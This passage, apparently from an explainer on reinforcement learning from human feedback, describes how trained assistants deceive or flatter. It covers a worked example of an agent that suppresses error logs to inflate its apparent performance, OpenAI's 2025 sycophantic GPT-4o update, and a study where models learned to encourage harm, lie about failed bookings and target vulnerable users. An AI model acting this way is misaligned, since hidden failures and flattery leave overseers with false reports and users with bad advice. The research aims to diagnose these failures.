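In one example, an assistant receives a reward of 1 for installing a graphics driver. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for graphics processors. Success adds 10 to the reward. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it by suppressing error messages, because the user dislikes not being told. The trainer sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failed attempt to install CUDA.

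Suppose the installation works half the time and the trainer thinks these two explanations equally likely. A log that mentions only the driver then seems worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 6) = −2. The table also shows a case in which the installation works one time in ten and the trainer is 90 per cent sure that such a log hides a failure.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
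|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant learns to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. The assistant makes the trainer overestimate its performance by more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. If the trainer's suspicion were above 83 per cent, the assistant would learn to log errors instead.

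In the second case, suspicion causes a different failure. The best choice is to stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so to show that it isn't hiding anything, the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, giving up true return so that the trainer underestimates the agent less. They prove that the learned policy must show at least one of the two failures if each course of events always produces the same observation and the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best.

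They also tried giving the algorithm the trainer's exact beliefs, which led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases, although they attributed one of these to luck. It failed in the first case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Feedback therefore can't determine a separate reward for each, and a reward that favours suppressing errors still fits the feedback. In practice, a designer would also have to find out what the trainer believes, which differs from person to person.

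### Approving of what pleases

A trainer can see a chatbot's whole reply and still reward the wrong thing, such as flattery or agreement with a mistaken claim. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a language model flatters or agrees in this way.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

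The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when users' ratings are good. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

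Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies, and repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
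|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | A good mood after taking it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

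The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in the therapy conversations when only 2 per cent of users would reward it. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Adapting in this way earns more approval than treating all users alike. If 2 per cent of users approve only of encouragement and the rest only of sound advice, giving everyone sound advice earns approval from 98 per cent of them, while adapting to each user earns it from all of them.

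Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations, but in the booking task it led the trained model to replace lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The study shows what training on such feedback can produce, but it didn't measure how often real users give it.

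*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports milder results from a test with real users. The test compared chatbots trained to earn "Love" reactions, using at least a million prompts for each. Users left more of these reactions as training gave the reactions more weight, but the version that gave them the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

### Sycophancy in 2026

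Models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a chatbot gave users 63 per cent more arguments for the choice they were leaning towards than against it. On average, 102 other models from 17 companies were about as sycophantic. Newer models were no worse than older ones.

It is less clear how much of this comes from human approval. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences. For each, they took how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

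| Dataset | Who chose | All claims, percentage points | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was small, and often strongest when the user was right. But the groups disagreed about invalid moral claims, so a model could learn to endorse such claims from one dataset and to challenge them from another. The groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

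Training can magnify a small preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, sycophancy grows if agreeing replies have a higher average learned reward than the others. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time, and agreeing replies have a learned reward 0.2 higher. Under the exp(r/λ) rule from the example of the flashy reply, the trained model agrees 55 per cent of the time when λ = 1 and 88 per cent when λ = 0.1. The paper proposes a penalty on agreement, which would be 0.2 in this example. To avoid penalising justified agreement, a designer would need to know when the user is wrong.

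In three open models, however, preference training added little sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested each model after every stage of training with three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that much sycophancy comes from earlier training, including the example replies that developers choose. It doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because the study didn't test adding live users' ratings.

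Users' ratings may still make sycophancy hard to remove. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 398 people discuss policy or get feedback on emails with one of four versions of a chatbot. In a separate test where the versions were pressed to change their answers, the one told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, and the ordinary version 59.6 per cent. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying, but they didn't rate two deliberately sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful. Training on such ratings would discourage a move towards accuracy without necessarily encouraging more flattery.

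Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Which errors average out

Despite these errors, human feedback can teach an agent quickly. One of the researchers in the museum study trained a Mario agent to score 120 points within 12 episodes, while an ordinary Sarsa agent needed about 500. A more elaborate version of Sarsa eventually did better, reaching 149 points, close to the best possible. In all three preference datasets, some of the approval was also well placed, because people preferred more agreeable replies when the user had made a valid factual claim.

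Random slips average out. If the corridor trainer hits the wrong key 10 per cent of the time, the average feedback for moving right falls from 1 to 0.85, and for moving left it rises from −0.5 to −0.35. Moving right still has the higher average, and with more presses the agent becomes less likely to rank the two moves wrongly by chance. Lang and colleagues show that some noise in what the trainer sees is also harmless if there is enough data and the trainer allows for the noise correctly.

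Collecting more feedback doesn't average out an error that trainers share. In the first installation example, hiding errors looks better by exactly 1, and a million more comparisons from the same kind of log would give the same result. Adding trainers helps if their quirks differ, but not if they all see the same log or enjoy the same flattery. More feedback from the start of a session also can't make up for a trainer's later inattention, because by then the agent may face situations that the early feedback didn't cover.

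Correcting errors of this kind requires different evidence. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on a partial view with a few that take more effort and are based on a full view. In the installation example, a trainer who checked the computer would find the failure that was missing from the log.
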